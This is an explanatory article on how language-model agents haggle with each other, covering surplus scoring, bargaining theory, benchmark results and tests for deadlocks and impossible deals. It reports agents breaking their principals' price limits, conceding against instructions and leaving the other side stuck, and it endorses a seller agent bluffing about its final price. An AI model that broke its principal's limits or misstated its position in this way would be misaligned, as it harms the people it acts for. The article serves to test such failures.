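# When language-model agents haggle with each other: deadlocks, loops, midpoint deals and concession spirals, and how to bound them

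## How two language-model agents haggle

Automated negotiation is bargaining by computer programs that act for people or firms. Until recently most of these programs exchanged only numbers. Newer ones use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, to bargain in ordinary prose. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) cite Walmart, where agents from the firm Pactum negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *Project Deal* (2026), run by the AI company Anthropic, agents on both sides struck 186 deals over employees' real belongings. A person bargaining with an agent decides when to reply and when to give up, but when two agents bargain, no person makes those decisions, and the haggle lasts as long as the program carrying their messages allows.

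### The terms of a bargain

In a simple example, a seller's agent lists an item at 100 and the buyer's agent opens at 40. Each agent bargains for a person or firm, called its principal. The seller's principal will not sell below 65, and the buyer's principal will not pay more than 80. Economists call these limits reservation prices, meaning the worst price each side should accept.

The bargaining zone is the range of prices between the two limits, 65 to 80. The surplus is the total gain from a deal, which equals the ceiling minus the floor, here 15. The price determines how the seller and buyer divide it. A deal at 75 gives the seller 10 and the buyer 5, while a deal at 67 gives the seller 2 and the buyer 13. Because the total is 15 either way, *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), a study of honesty among bargaining agents, distinguishes the surplus from the "seller's advantage", the seller's gain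 minus the buyer's. The advantage is 5 at a price of 75 and zero at 72.50, halfway between the two reservation prices. The midpoint of the two opening offers is lower, at 70.

If the seller's floor were 85, no price would suit both principals, so the zone would be empty. The right result would then be an impasse, where one side says it is leaving and the haggle ends without a deal. Agents cannot tell in advance whether a deal is possible. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament over 600 product listings and set the reservation prices so that 200 had no possible deal. Neither agent was told which ones.

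### What an agent consists of

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) defines a bargaining agent as a model that works with fixed instructions, the dialogue so far and a set of permitted actions. Each turn is one message from one agent, and the model runs only during its own turn. The surrounding program sends it the instructions, dialogue and permitted actions as a single text, and the model writes a reply. The program then carries out any action in the reply and passes the visible part to the other agent.

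The instructions, or system prompt, come from the principal or from whoever built the agent. Bergemann and colleagues' prompts contain the agent's role, a description of the item, the reservation price, a formula for the gain from a deal, and advice on tactics, such as opening far from the reservation price and making each concession smaller than the last. The buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, is stricter. Under it, the agent may accept only at or below its reservation price, and must never lower an earlier offer or disclose the reservation price in a message.

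These limits are sentences in the prompt, which the model usually obeys but can break. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models from 2024 and 2025, agents broke their limits in fewer than 1% of haggles where a deal was possible. Where no deal was possible, seller agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold below their floor 2.3% of the time, while those running on OpenAI's o3 never did.

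An agent acts through tools, commands that the surrounding program can execute. Bergemann and colleagues supply tools to propose a price, accept or reject the other side's price, send a message, look up past market prices, quit, and wait for an answer. They separate offers from messages because prose is ambiguous. A buyer who writes that similar items go for 70 may be bidding 70 or only making an argument. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets its agents bargain in free prose, so it needs another model, GPT-4o, to read each exchange, extract the latest price and judge whether the buyer has accepted. An error by GPT-4o would change the recorded outcome even if both agents had behaved correctly.

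Each agent receives the item description and every offer and message so far, but not the other side's reservation price, instructions or private reasoning. In the Bergemann set-up, the model writes its reasoning in a block that the program withholds from the opponent.

### One haggle, turn by turn

With the example's limits and openings, a haggle might run as in the table. The offers after the openings are invented.

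| Turn | Agent | Visible move | What accepting would bring the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | Lists at 100 | Buyer loses 20 |
| 2 | Buyer | Offers 40 | Seller loses 25 |
| 3 | Seller | Offers 88 | Buyer loses 8 |
| 4 | Buyer | Offers 55 | Seller loses 10 |
| 5 | Seller | Offers 80 | Buyer gains 0 |
| 6 | Buyer | Offers 66 | Seller gains 1 |
| 7 | Seller | Offers 75 | Buyer gains 5 |
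| 8 | Buyer | Accepts 75 | Deal: seller gains 10, buyer gains 5 |

The list price counts as the seller's first offer, as it does in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018), a study of haggling on eBay. Before turn 2, the program sends the buyer's model its instructions, which include the ceiling of 80, and a transcript whose only entry is the list price of 100. The model works out in private that 100 is above 80, so it may not accept, and it calls the command for a new offer with the number 40. The program adds this offer to the transcript and calls the seller's model, whose instructions include the floor of 65 but not the buyer's ceiling.

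From turn 5 onwards, a deal within both limits is available, but neither agent can know it. When the seller drops from 80 to 75, it gives up 5 that the buyer's principal could have paid. The buyer could have held at 66, and the seller's principal would still have gained. Haggling largely consists of guessing the other agent's limit from the pattern of its offers and the accompanying talk.

The exchange ends at turn 8 because the program stops calling the models once one side accepts. If the buyer had answered 75 with 68, the program would have called the seller's model again, because a counteroffer from one side triggers a reply from the other. The protocol is the set of rules for which messages are allowed, in what order, and when the exchange ends. In the protocol that Bergemann and colleagues use, a haggle ends when one side accepts, when one side gives a command to quit, or after ten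 rounds.

Agents can haggle in self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself, or in cross-play, where two different models bargain. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark drawn from business-school negotiation exercises, calls self-play "mirror-play". Identical copies may split the surplus unevenly, since one buys and the other sells. Liang and Xu found that in self-play the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

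Copies of a model share the same training. A model first learns to predict text, and post-training then makes it a helpful assistant, for instance through example conversations and people's ratings of its replies. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the training of general-purpose models rewards fluency and agreeableness, which suits a negotiator badly. That is a plausible reason for two agents to fail in the same way at the same time, but the researchers' tournament was not designed to isolate it.

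### What a person contributes to the pace

People haggle briefly. Backus and colleagues examined about 25 million exchanges on eBay's Best Offer, which lets a buyer propose less than the listed price. Each side could make three offers, and each offer lapsed after 48 hours. The average exchange had only 1.66 offers, and 45% ended in agreement. Only about 1.1% reached the limit on offers, so most ended because somebody accepted or lost interest.

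One reason is that making an offer takes some effort, whatever the item is worth. Backus and colleagues found that people were more willing to go back and forth over expensive items, while buyers of very cheap items more often paid the list price and sellers of cheap items tended to take the first offer. This fits a fixed amount of effort per offer better than an amount that rises with the value at stake. They also note that without this effort, players could keep bargaining when there is no surplus to gain.

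Delay also affects how the other side responds. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the same eBay data and found that buyers took 6.1 hours on average to make a counteroffer and sellers took 5.4. When a seller took twice the average time, the buyer became 6.3% less likely to counter and somewhat more likely to decline. To separate the effect of delay from other features of the negotiation, Fong and Waisman used the same person's behavior in earlier, unrelated negotiations. They think a slow reply signals that the sender has little to gain from a deal, although they cannot tell from the data whether anyone delays on purpose.

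People are also reluctant to haggle. Nautilus' *Americans Don't Seem to Enjoy Negotiating* describes a survey in which people said they passed up about half of their chances to negotiate. Haggling takes time, customers worry about looking stingy, and repeating the same offer is embarrassing. These pressures keep human haggling short, but they can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Freyberger and Larsen estimate in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets* that for the median eBay product, 43% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

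When both sides are automated, nearly all the pressures that push people to stop haggling disappear. Replies take seconds, so neither side can learn anything from a long silence. Continuing doesn't use up anyone's afternoon, and nothing in the set-up makes an offer harder to repeat the ninth time than the first. An agent can walk away only through a quit command, which the model may or may not use. Haggling still costs a little money. GPT-4.1 cost $8 per million output tokens (fragments of words) when Bergemann and colleagues ran their tournament, so 600 words of haggling would have cost under a cent to write, plus the charge for rereading the instructions and transcript at every turn. The principal pays this bill, and it doesn't affect the agent's next offer unless the instructions mention it.

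A time limit is a weak substitute for a turn limit. Sehgal and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract in four, five or six minutes, with each message using up the time it would take to say aloud. Agents told only the total time at the start reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, while those also told the seconds remaining at every turn reached 97 deals. The same model could bargain, since it reached agreement in 98% to 100% of cases when the limit was five to nine turns. It is unclear whether the model lost track of time or merely lacked a reminder, and in follow-up runs a phrase that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than a countdown. The effect also varied between models. Still, agents can't be relied on to hurry as a deadline approaches.

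The principal can write impatience into the instructions. Liang and Xu gave agents a discount factor in the prompt, a number that shrinks the value of a deal with every further round. This number need not match what the principal actually loses from delay, and it had by far the strongest influence on how the agents divided the surplus. Bargaining took longer without discounting in the prompt, but recent models still usually reach a deal. Across the study's 9,840 negotiations, agents agreed 98.9% of the time and took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the game-theoretical benchmark. However, those prompts spelled out the payoffs in full, which a hurried principal may not do.

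With no human setting the pace, the haggling stops only when an agent deliberately ends it or a rule in the program does. If an agent sends a polite closing line without an acceptance or a quit command, the program delivers it like any other message and calls the other model, whose reply prompts another.

Haggling between language-model agents goes wrong in four main ways. In a deadlock, the agents neither agree nor leave, and the haggle continues until something outside stops it. In a loop, the agents send messages that repeat earlier ones in substance and change no terms. This usually leads to runaway message volume, in which messages and model calls keep growing after they have stopped affecting the outcome. In a midpoint settlement, the agents agree on a deal at or near the average of their offers, such as 70 after openings of 100 and 40, without regard to either side's reservation price.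 In a concession spiral, one side repeatedly worsens its own terms without getting anything in return, as when the buyer climbs from 40 to 60, 75 and then 90 while the seller stays at 100.

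## Running a trial and scoring it against what was possible

A firm can look for these failures before any money is at stake by having its agent haggle a few hundred times with a likely counterpart. The firm sets both reservation prices and tells each agent only its own. It can then work out the best available result in every case and compare it with what the agents got. In a live negotiation nobody knows both prices, so a buyer who paid 79 never learns that the seller would have taken 66.

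### Why the deal rate misleads

The deal rate, the share of haggles that end in agreement, is the easiest figure to collect, but an agent can push it to 100% by accepting whatever the other side proposes. A seller's agent that closes every haggle at its floor of 65 gains nothing for its principal. When the seller's floor is 85 and the buyer's ceiling is 80, any agreement loses money for at least one principal, so a high deal rate in such cases is a bad result.

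The deal rate also does little to separate models, because most of them nearly always reach a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bought from simulated suppliers. Of the 12,060 negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal, and no model closed fewer than 96%. The prices they obtained differed much more. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81, and none bargained a supplier down to its cost. Leading models in *TERMS-Bench* likewise closed almost every possible deal but differed in how much they gained. The deal rate in *E-Commerce Bench* also leaves out the 10.9% of sessions that a model opened and never came back to, which a tester looking for stalled negotiations would want to include.

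A better score is the deal rate multiplied by the average share of the surplus the agent wins when it agrees, counting only haggles where a deal was possible. An agent that closes every haggle and wins 20% of the surplus scores 0.20, while one that closes 80% of them and wins half the surplus scores 0.40, twice as much for its principal despite the lower deal rate.

Haggles where no price could suit both sides need a separate count of how often the agent agreed anyway. Some trials include no such haggles. *Used Car Salesbots* draws new reservation prices each time but always sets the buyer's ceiling above the seller's floor, so it cannot show whether an agent would walk away when it should.

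### Scoring a single haggle

The shares of the surplus follow directly from the reservation prices:

seller's share = (price − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

buyer's share = (ceiling − price) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 65 and a ceiling of 80, a price of 75 gives the seller 10/15, or 67%, and the buyer 33%.

Efficiency measures how much of the possible gain the two sides created together, however they divided it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives the general formula:

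efficiency = total value of the actual outcome to all agents ÷ total value of the best possible outcome

Discounted efficiency also charges for delay. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a gain loses a tenth of its value with each further round:

discounted efficiency = efficiency × (discount factor)^(round of agreement − 1)

A surplus of 15 agreed in round 3 is therefore worth 15 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 12.15, and discounted efficiency is 81%.

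| Outcome | Seller's share | Buyer's share | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 75 in round 1 | 67% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Deal at 75 in round 3 | 67% | 33% | 100% | 81% |
| Deal at 67 in round 3 | 13% | 87% | 100% | 81% |
| Deal at 90 in round 1 | 167% | −67% | 100% | 100% |
| No deal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The deal at 90 gets full marks for efficiency even though the buyer's principal loses 10 on it, because the price only moves money from one side to the other and leaves the total at 15. In a haggle over one item and one price, efficiency therefore measures only whether a deal happened, so testers need to count broken limits separately. Liang and Xu do this, and they leave loss-making deals out of their average shares, which a figure like 167% would distort.

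A trial that discounts surplus should also define a round, because different definitions can give very different discounted efficiencies for identical behaviour. Liang and Xu count each offer and the reply to it as one round. By that count, the eight-turn haggle that ended at 75 took seven rounds, and its surplus is worth 15 × 0.9^6, or 7.97. If a round means one message from each side, the same haggle ended in round 4 and its surplus is worth 10.94.

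If the two sides have different discount factors, their gains shrink at different rates, so the total also depends on the price. Suppose the seller's factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.4. A deal at 75 in round 3 is then worth 8.1 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, or 8.9 in total. A deal at 67 in the same round is worth only 3.7 in total, because more of the gain goes to the buyer, whose gain shrinks faster.

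### What theory predicts, and why it needs a cost of delay

A seller's share of 67% might reflect a skilful agent, or it might be what any two competent bargainers would have reached. To tell which, a tester needs a prediction of what competent bargainers would agree on. The standard one comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). In its model, two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses, and after a refusal they swap roles. The player who proposes first has discount factor d1, and the other has d2.

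Suppose the seller opens. Call the seller's share x when the seller is proposing, and the buyer's share y when the buyer is proposing. A buyer who refuses can get y one round later, which is worth d2 × y today. The seller need offer no more than that, and keeps x = 1 − d2 × y. The same reasoning one round later gives y = 1 − d1 × x. Putting the second equation into the first yields

opener's share = (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2)

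Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium split, the only one where neither player could gain by changing strategy at any point. When both factors are 0.9, the opener gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. On a surplus of 15, that is 7.89, so the price is 72.89 if the seller opens and 72.11 if the buyer does. Patience matters far more than going first. If the seller opens with a factor of 0.9 and the buyer has a factor of 0.4, the seller gets 94% and the price is 79.06. If the factors are reversed and the seller still opens, the seller gets 16% and the price is 67.34. In every case the players agree in the first round, since each can foresee how the other would respond to a refusal.

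The model assumes that both players know the size of the pie. The agents in the example don't, so some back-and-forth is reasonable while each learns about the other's limit. A tester should treat the formula as a reference point, not a standard every haggle should meet.

Rubinstein also analyzed the case where each round costs a fixed sum instead of a fraction. If the opener's cost is lower than the other player's, the opener gets the whole pie. If it is higher, the opener gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost. A seller who opens and pays 2 cents a round against a buyer who pays 1 cent would get 1 cent of the 15. We shouldn't expect a language model to bargain like this, but the result shows how much the theory's prediction depends on the cost of waiting, which for two agents may be a fraction of a cent that neither set of instructions mentions.

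If delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, both discount factors equal 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Liang and Xu note that the game then has a continuum of equilibrium divisions. Any price between 65 and 80 could be the outcome. A buyer holding out for 67 and a seller holding out for 75 both lose nothing by refusing once more. The agents therefore have no incentive to close sooner, although they may close out of habit or because the program sets a last round.

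Even a very small loss from delay makes the theory predict a single price again. If both sides have the same discount factor, the opener's share approaches one half as that factor approaches 1, which here means a price of 72.50. That is also the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which *Used Car Salesbots* uses as a yardstick. At 72.50 the product is 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25, while at 75 it is 10 × 5 = 50.

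### Scoring agents against an equilibrium

Liang and Xu tested agents against a more demanding version of this theory, in which one side has private information. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it at 60. They bargain over an order quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree, and if they don't, both get nothing.

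Efficiency here can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, because the quantity determines the total profit and the payment divides it. When the resale price is twice the production cost, the best order is about equal to average demand, and a deal for 60 units wastes money in either case.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts the offer. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round 2. Averaging these cases gives the benchmark's 1.25 rounds.

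In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves. Liang and Xu varied the demand, the opener and the discount factors, and ran each combination 15 times per model, for a total of 2,160 haggles. The agreement rate of 98.9% and the average of 2.98 rounds come from these haggles. The agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, but after discounting they kept only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

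The discount factors in that calculation ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round, which is severe for an exchange that lasts seconds. With both factors at 0.9, discounted efficiency was 74.7%. Liang and Xu treat the measure as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms would lose, but it does change the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash both reached 98.7% efficiency before discounting. Qwen3-Max needed 3.75 rounds and came last after discounting, at 50.8%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash needed 2.45 rounds and scored 79.3%.

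The deal rate would have hidden most of what went wrong, because failed haggles accounted for only about a quarter of the surplus that the agents lost before discounting. Nearly two thirds of the loss came from deals that were profitable for both sides but on poor terms, and the rest came from deals that lost money for one side. The cheapest tier of models reached agreement 96.8% of the time, but in 19.2% of its deals at least one agent accepted a loss against its instructions. That figure was 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and zero for the three most capable models.

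In one extension, Liang and Xu had the agents exchange only numbers and decisions, with no prose. In another, they removed every mention of discounting from the prompts and compared the results with those from the haggles in which both discount factors had been 0.9.

| Condition | Haggles | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, offers with prose | 2,160 | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% |
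| Offers without prose | 2,160 | 96.4% | 3.15 | 92.8% |
| Both discount factors 0.9 | 540 | 98.0% | 3.39 | 95.2% |
| No discounting | 540 | 98.1% | 4.02 | 94.9% |

Removing prose did little harm to the strongest models, which still agreed every time, but it cut the agreement rate among the cheapest models from 96.8% to 90.6%. It also raised the buyer's share in GPT-4o-mini's negotiations from 39.8% to 64.1%. A firm that switches its agents from prose to numbers for safety should therefore repeat its trial.

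Even without discounting, the agents still reached a deal in nearly every negotiation. But the prompts still mentioned the ten-round cap and the zero payoff for missing it, so the agents had a reason to finish that the theory leaves out by assuming delay has no penalty. The trial doesn't show what the same agents would do with no cap.

Results also depend on the opponent. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus, which could mean that it is a strong buyer or a weak seller. Its results against other models support the second explanation, since it kept only 27.3% of the surplus when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself but took 66.7% as a buyer against the other two models. A firm that knows which model its counterpart uses should test that pairing in both roles.

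A firm should score trials with its own cost of delay, even if it puts a different number in the prompt. Liang and Xu tested different numbers for a principal whose true discount factor was 0.9. Sellers had the best average payoff with all nine models when the prompt gave the true factor. With five of the nine models, buyers earned more when the prompt described them as less patient than their principal. Liang and Xu chose the best settings from the same data they used to measure the gain, so a firm that uses a different number in the prompt should test it on new haggles.

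### A trial that counts failures

Zhu and colleagues ran a consumer trial that is simpler and easier to copy. They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronic devices and homes, with their retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each one cost the seller. They sampled 50 of these products and gave the buyer five different budgets for each, making 250 cases. Each of nine models played buyer and seller against all nine, including itself, making 81 pairings. Running every case with every pairing took 20,250 negotiations, each limited to 30 rounds.

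The budgets are well chosen because they let the same set of products test both how well an agent bargains and whether it can walk away. With a list price of 100 and a seller's cost of 65, they would be 120 (a fifth above the list price), 100 (the list price), 82.50 (halfway between list price and cost), 65 (the cost) and 52 (a fifth below the cost). At 120 the budget puts no pressure on the buyer. At 65 only one price is acceptable to both sides. At 52 the bargaining zone is empty, so any deal must break at least one side's limit, and a price of 58 would break both.

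The researchers measured the following failures. The examples use the same list price and cost.

| Failure | How Zhu and colleagues measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-budget deal | Deals above the buyer's budget ÷ all haggles | Budget 82.50, deal at 85 |
| Below-cost deal | Deals below the seller's cost ÷ all haggles | Deal at 60 |
| Overpayment | Deals above the list price ÷ all deals | Budget 120, deal at 105 |
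| Deadlock | Haggles that reach round 30 with neither a deal nor a refusal ÷ all haggles | Buyer still at 52, seller still at 65 |
| Early settlement | Compare (list price − final price) ÷ list price across budgets | 5% off with a budget of 120, 25% off with a budget of 82.50 |

Deals that broke a limit were uncommon in the stronger models and frequent in the weaker ones:

| Model | Out-of-budget deals | Below-cost deals |
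|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk when the buyer's budget is low. No buyer exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the list price, so every violation came from the three lower budget levels. If each level supplied a fifth of the haggles, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in nearly 20% of the haggles at those three levels. Sellers sold at a loss most often when the buyer's budget was below cost, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those haggles. o4-mini occasionally sold below cost at this level but never at any other.

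The usual scoring can count a deal as a gain for the buyer even when the buyer pays more than the list price. This overpayment happened mostly when the buyer had the largest budget, and it affected GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models, but not the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller often asked for the buyer's budget early, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then aimed for that number even where it was above the list price. If a buyer with a budget of 120 pays 105 for an item listed at 100, a tester who treats the budget as the reservation price would credit the buyer with a gain of 15, although the buyer could have paid 100 without haggling. The ceiling used for scoring should be the lower of the budget and the price at which the buyer could get the item without haggling.

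Deadlocks were most common among weaker buyer models with budgets too low for a deal, and Qwen2.5-7B was the worst affected. The buyer would keep asking for a reduction after the seller had stated its lowest price. Any negotiation that reached round 30 was recorded as a rejection, which is also the correct result when no deal is possible. A tester who looked only at outcomes would give a stuck agent credit for walking away. Zhu and colleagues read the transcripts by hand to separate deadlocks from deliberate rejections.

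Buyers with generous budgets settled early, accepting the seller's price as soon as it fell within budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. The average discount fell as the budget rose, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because if a buyer respects a limit of 82.50, any deal it accepts is at least 17.5% off the list price of 100, however badly it bargains. The fairer comparison is between the two budgets at and above the list price, since neither forces a discount.

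The trial also gives more evidence against scoring agents by deal rate. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed more deals than most but on thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but closed few. GPT-4.1 balanced deal rate and margin, and made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. The choice of seller had a larger effect than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by 14.9 points across sellers when it was buying.

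The money figures are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues compared uneven pairings with two copies of DeepSeek-R1, using 39 cases that every pairing completed. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few homes must dominate these averages. The percentages are also relative to price, not profit. If the seller in the example received 14% less than 75, the price would be about 64.50, and a profit of 10 would become a loss. Scoring by share of the surplus avoids both problems.

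### Newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, and several were already old when the trial ran. More recent trials suggest that the strongest models now break their limits very rarely. The flagship models Liang and Xu tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, made no loss-making deals with their own copies and only three in the 1,440 haggles between different firms' models. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

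These trials don't repeat the hardest part of Zhu and colleagues' design, the haggles in which no profitable deal is possible. Liang and Xu's set-up always allows a profitable contract, so it doesn't test whether a newer model would leave an impossible haggle or stay to the last round. In their main experiment, 24 of the 2,160 haggles hit the ten-round cap, and in all 24 the agents missed a deal that was possible.

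The closest newer counterpart is the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, which put every model against every other and included cases with no possible deal. Its results differ from Zhu and colleagues' on one point. In the earlier study, GPT-4o-mini earned high margins but made few sales, whereas the tournament's top-performing model had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. That model opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. The most accommodating buyer came last on both scores. Weaker models did well only when the bargaining zone was wide, so a trial that uses only wide zones will overstate their ability. A zone of 2 or 3 on an item listed at 100 is a better test than one of 30.

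*E-Commerce Bench* covers more models but has them negotiate with simulated suppliers. The choice of model affected the negotiation score about four times as much as the supplier's behaviour style did. This fits a setting with scripted counterparts, but assuming the same when two language models negotiate would be risky, given how much Qwen3-Max's results depended on its opponent.

### What simulated haggles cannot show

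Every trial described here gives the agents exact limits. A real principal may say only that it wants a good price, or may not know the most it would pay. Liang and Xu also told each agent the other's discount factor. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the patterns they found hold when one side's urgency is hidden, as it usually is.

The trials also leave out most of what surrounds a real purchase. A simulated buyer generally has one seller and no future business to protect, and Liang and Xu set the value of walking away to zero. They also removed the approval steps and profit checks that a firm would normally have, to see how the models behave alone. A firm can therefore use their rates of loss-making deals to decide which safeguards it needs, but not to predict its own losses.

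Results from one set of conditions may not carry over to another. When Liang and Xu doubled the resale price, the buyer's share in GPT-4o-mini's haggles rose from 39.8% to 67.1%, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. Wording also affects results, and opening offers tend to pull the final price towards them. A firm should therefore run its trial with the prompts, prices and opening rules it intends to use, and repeat the trial when a provider updates its model.

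It is also hard to tell which agent caused a bad result. A buyer that wins 80% of the surplus may be strong or may have met a weak seller. *TERMS-Bench* deals with this by replacing the counterpart with a program whose behaviour the tester knows completely, but this means it no longer tests two models together. The software that reads the transcripts can also make mistakes. Liang and Xu used one model to extract the agreed terms, then had a model from a different firm do the same for 300 haggles. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal and differed on one payment. Any trial that allows prices in free prose needs a check like this.

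Rare failures are the hardest to measure. If an agent makes no bad deal in 15 haggles, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The three flagship models Liang and Xu tested made none in 720 haggles with their own copies, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.4%. At that rate, a firm whose agents complete 10,000 haggles a week could still see about 40 bad deals.

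## Recognising a deadlock

When two agents reach the round limit without a deal, the log of refused offers may not be enough to tell why. A deal may have been impossible, the agents may have missed a possible one, or one agent may have kept haggling after the other had named its final price.

| Case | Test | Right ending |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining zone | The seller's floor is above the buyer's ceiling | Either agent leaves |
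| Unfound zone | The floor is at or below the ceiling, but no deal follows | A deal between the two limits |
| Refusal to stop | One side states a final price and holds it, and the other keeps asking without accepting or leaving | The asker accepts if the price is within its limit, and otherwise leaves |

When a zone exists, the offers show how the agents missed it. With the original limits of 65 for the seller and 80 for the buyer, a seller that stops at 84 and a buyer that stops at 60 have both conceded too little, since neither has made an offer the other could accept. If the seller comes down to 78 and the buyer still refuses, the buyer has turned down a gain of 2.

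To test for a refusal to stop, the tester starts at the turn where one side calls its price final. If that side later improves its price, asking again was worthwhile. If the price doesn't change over the next two or three turns, the tester can count how often the other side asked again. This case can overlap with the other two, which concern whether a deal was possible, so a tester should record both the agent's behaviour and whether a deal was possible for every log.

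The first two tests work only in a trial, but an agent can run the third in a live haggle, because it only has to compare the stated price with its own limit.

### A haggle with no possible price

Suppose the buyer's ceiling in the running example falls to 60 while the seller's floor stays at 65. The seller has no information about the change, so it makes the same offers as before up to turn 7. The gap is the seller's latest price minus the buyer's latest price.

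| Turn | Agent | Move | Gap | What the buyer can work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | Lists at 100 | – | 100 is above its ceiling |
| 2 | Buyer | Offers 40 | 60 | |
| 3 | Seller | Offers 88 | 48 | A cut of 12 |
| 4 | Buyer | Offers 50 | 38 | |
| 5 | Seller | Offers 80 | 30 | A cut of 8, heading for about 64 |
| 6 | Buyer | Offers 55 | 25 | |
| 7 | Seller | Offers 75 | 20 | A cut of 5, heading for about 67 |
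| 8 | Buyer | Offers 60, its ceiling | 15 | It has nothing more to offer |
| 9 | Seller | Says 72 is its final price | 12 | 72 is above its ceiling |
| **10** | **Buyer** | **Leaves** | | **Impasse, the correct result** |

The gap shrinks at every turn, which looks like progress although no deal is possible. The size of the seller's cuts is more informative. If each cut is a constant fraction of the one before, the offers approach a limit:

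estimated limit = latest offer − latest cut × r ÷ (1 − r), where r = latest cut ÷ previous cut

At turn 5, r is 8/12, so the estimate is 80 − 16 = 64. At turn 7, r is 5/8 and the estimate is 66.67. Both estimates are above the buyer's ceiling. The seller can apply the same method to the buyer's offers of 40, 50 and 55, which point to a ceiling of 60.

This estimate is rough, because an agent told to make ever smaller concessions will produce shrinking cuts whatever its real limit. The buyer therefore checks it at turn 8 by offering its full ceiling. Doing so earlier would give away the buyer's whole gain if the zone of agreement were wide, but by turn 8 there is little gain left to protect. The seller's refusal means that only a large further cut could produce a deal, and at turn 9 the seller rules one out. The seller is bluffing, since it could go down to 65, but even that is above the buyer's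 ceiling.

On turn 10, a stuck buyer would ask for 60 again. The seller would repeat 72, and the two could continue like this until the program stopped them.

### How often models leave an impossible haggle

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how *TERMS-Bench* builds such cases. The program draws a midpoint and a gap, then sets the buyer's ceiling half the gap below the midpoint and the seller's floor half the gap above it. A midpoint of 62.50 and a gap of 5 give the limits in the log above. Each impossible case is paired with one that uses the same random draws but has a bargaining zone. Cases with small gaps are the hardest to recognise, because the offers look much like those made when the bargaining zone is narrow. The researchers also rate a case as harder when the counterpart is friendly, since it concedes more readily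 and makes a deal seem close.

The scripted counterpart never breaks its hidden limit, and the language model that words its decisions cannot change them. The counterpart can leave from the fifth of ten rounds onwards, but only in response to an offer beyond its limit, and it is more likely to leave the further the offer is beyond that limit. On a price range of 100, a buyer's offer 10 below the seller's floor has about an 18% chance of making the seller leave in round 5, and an offer 25 below has about a 95% chance.

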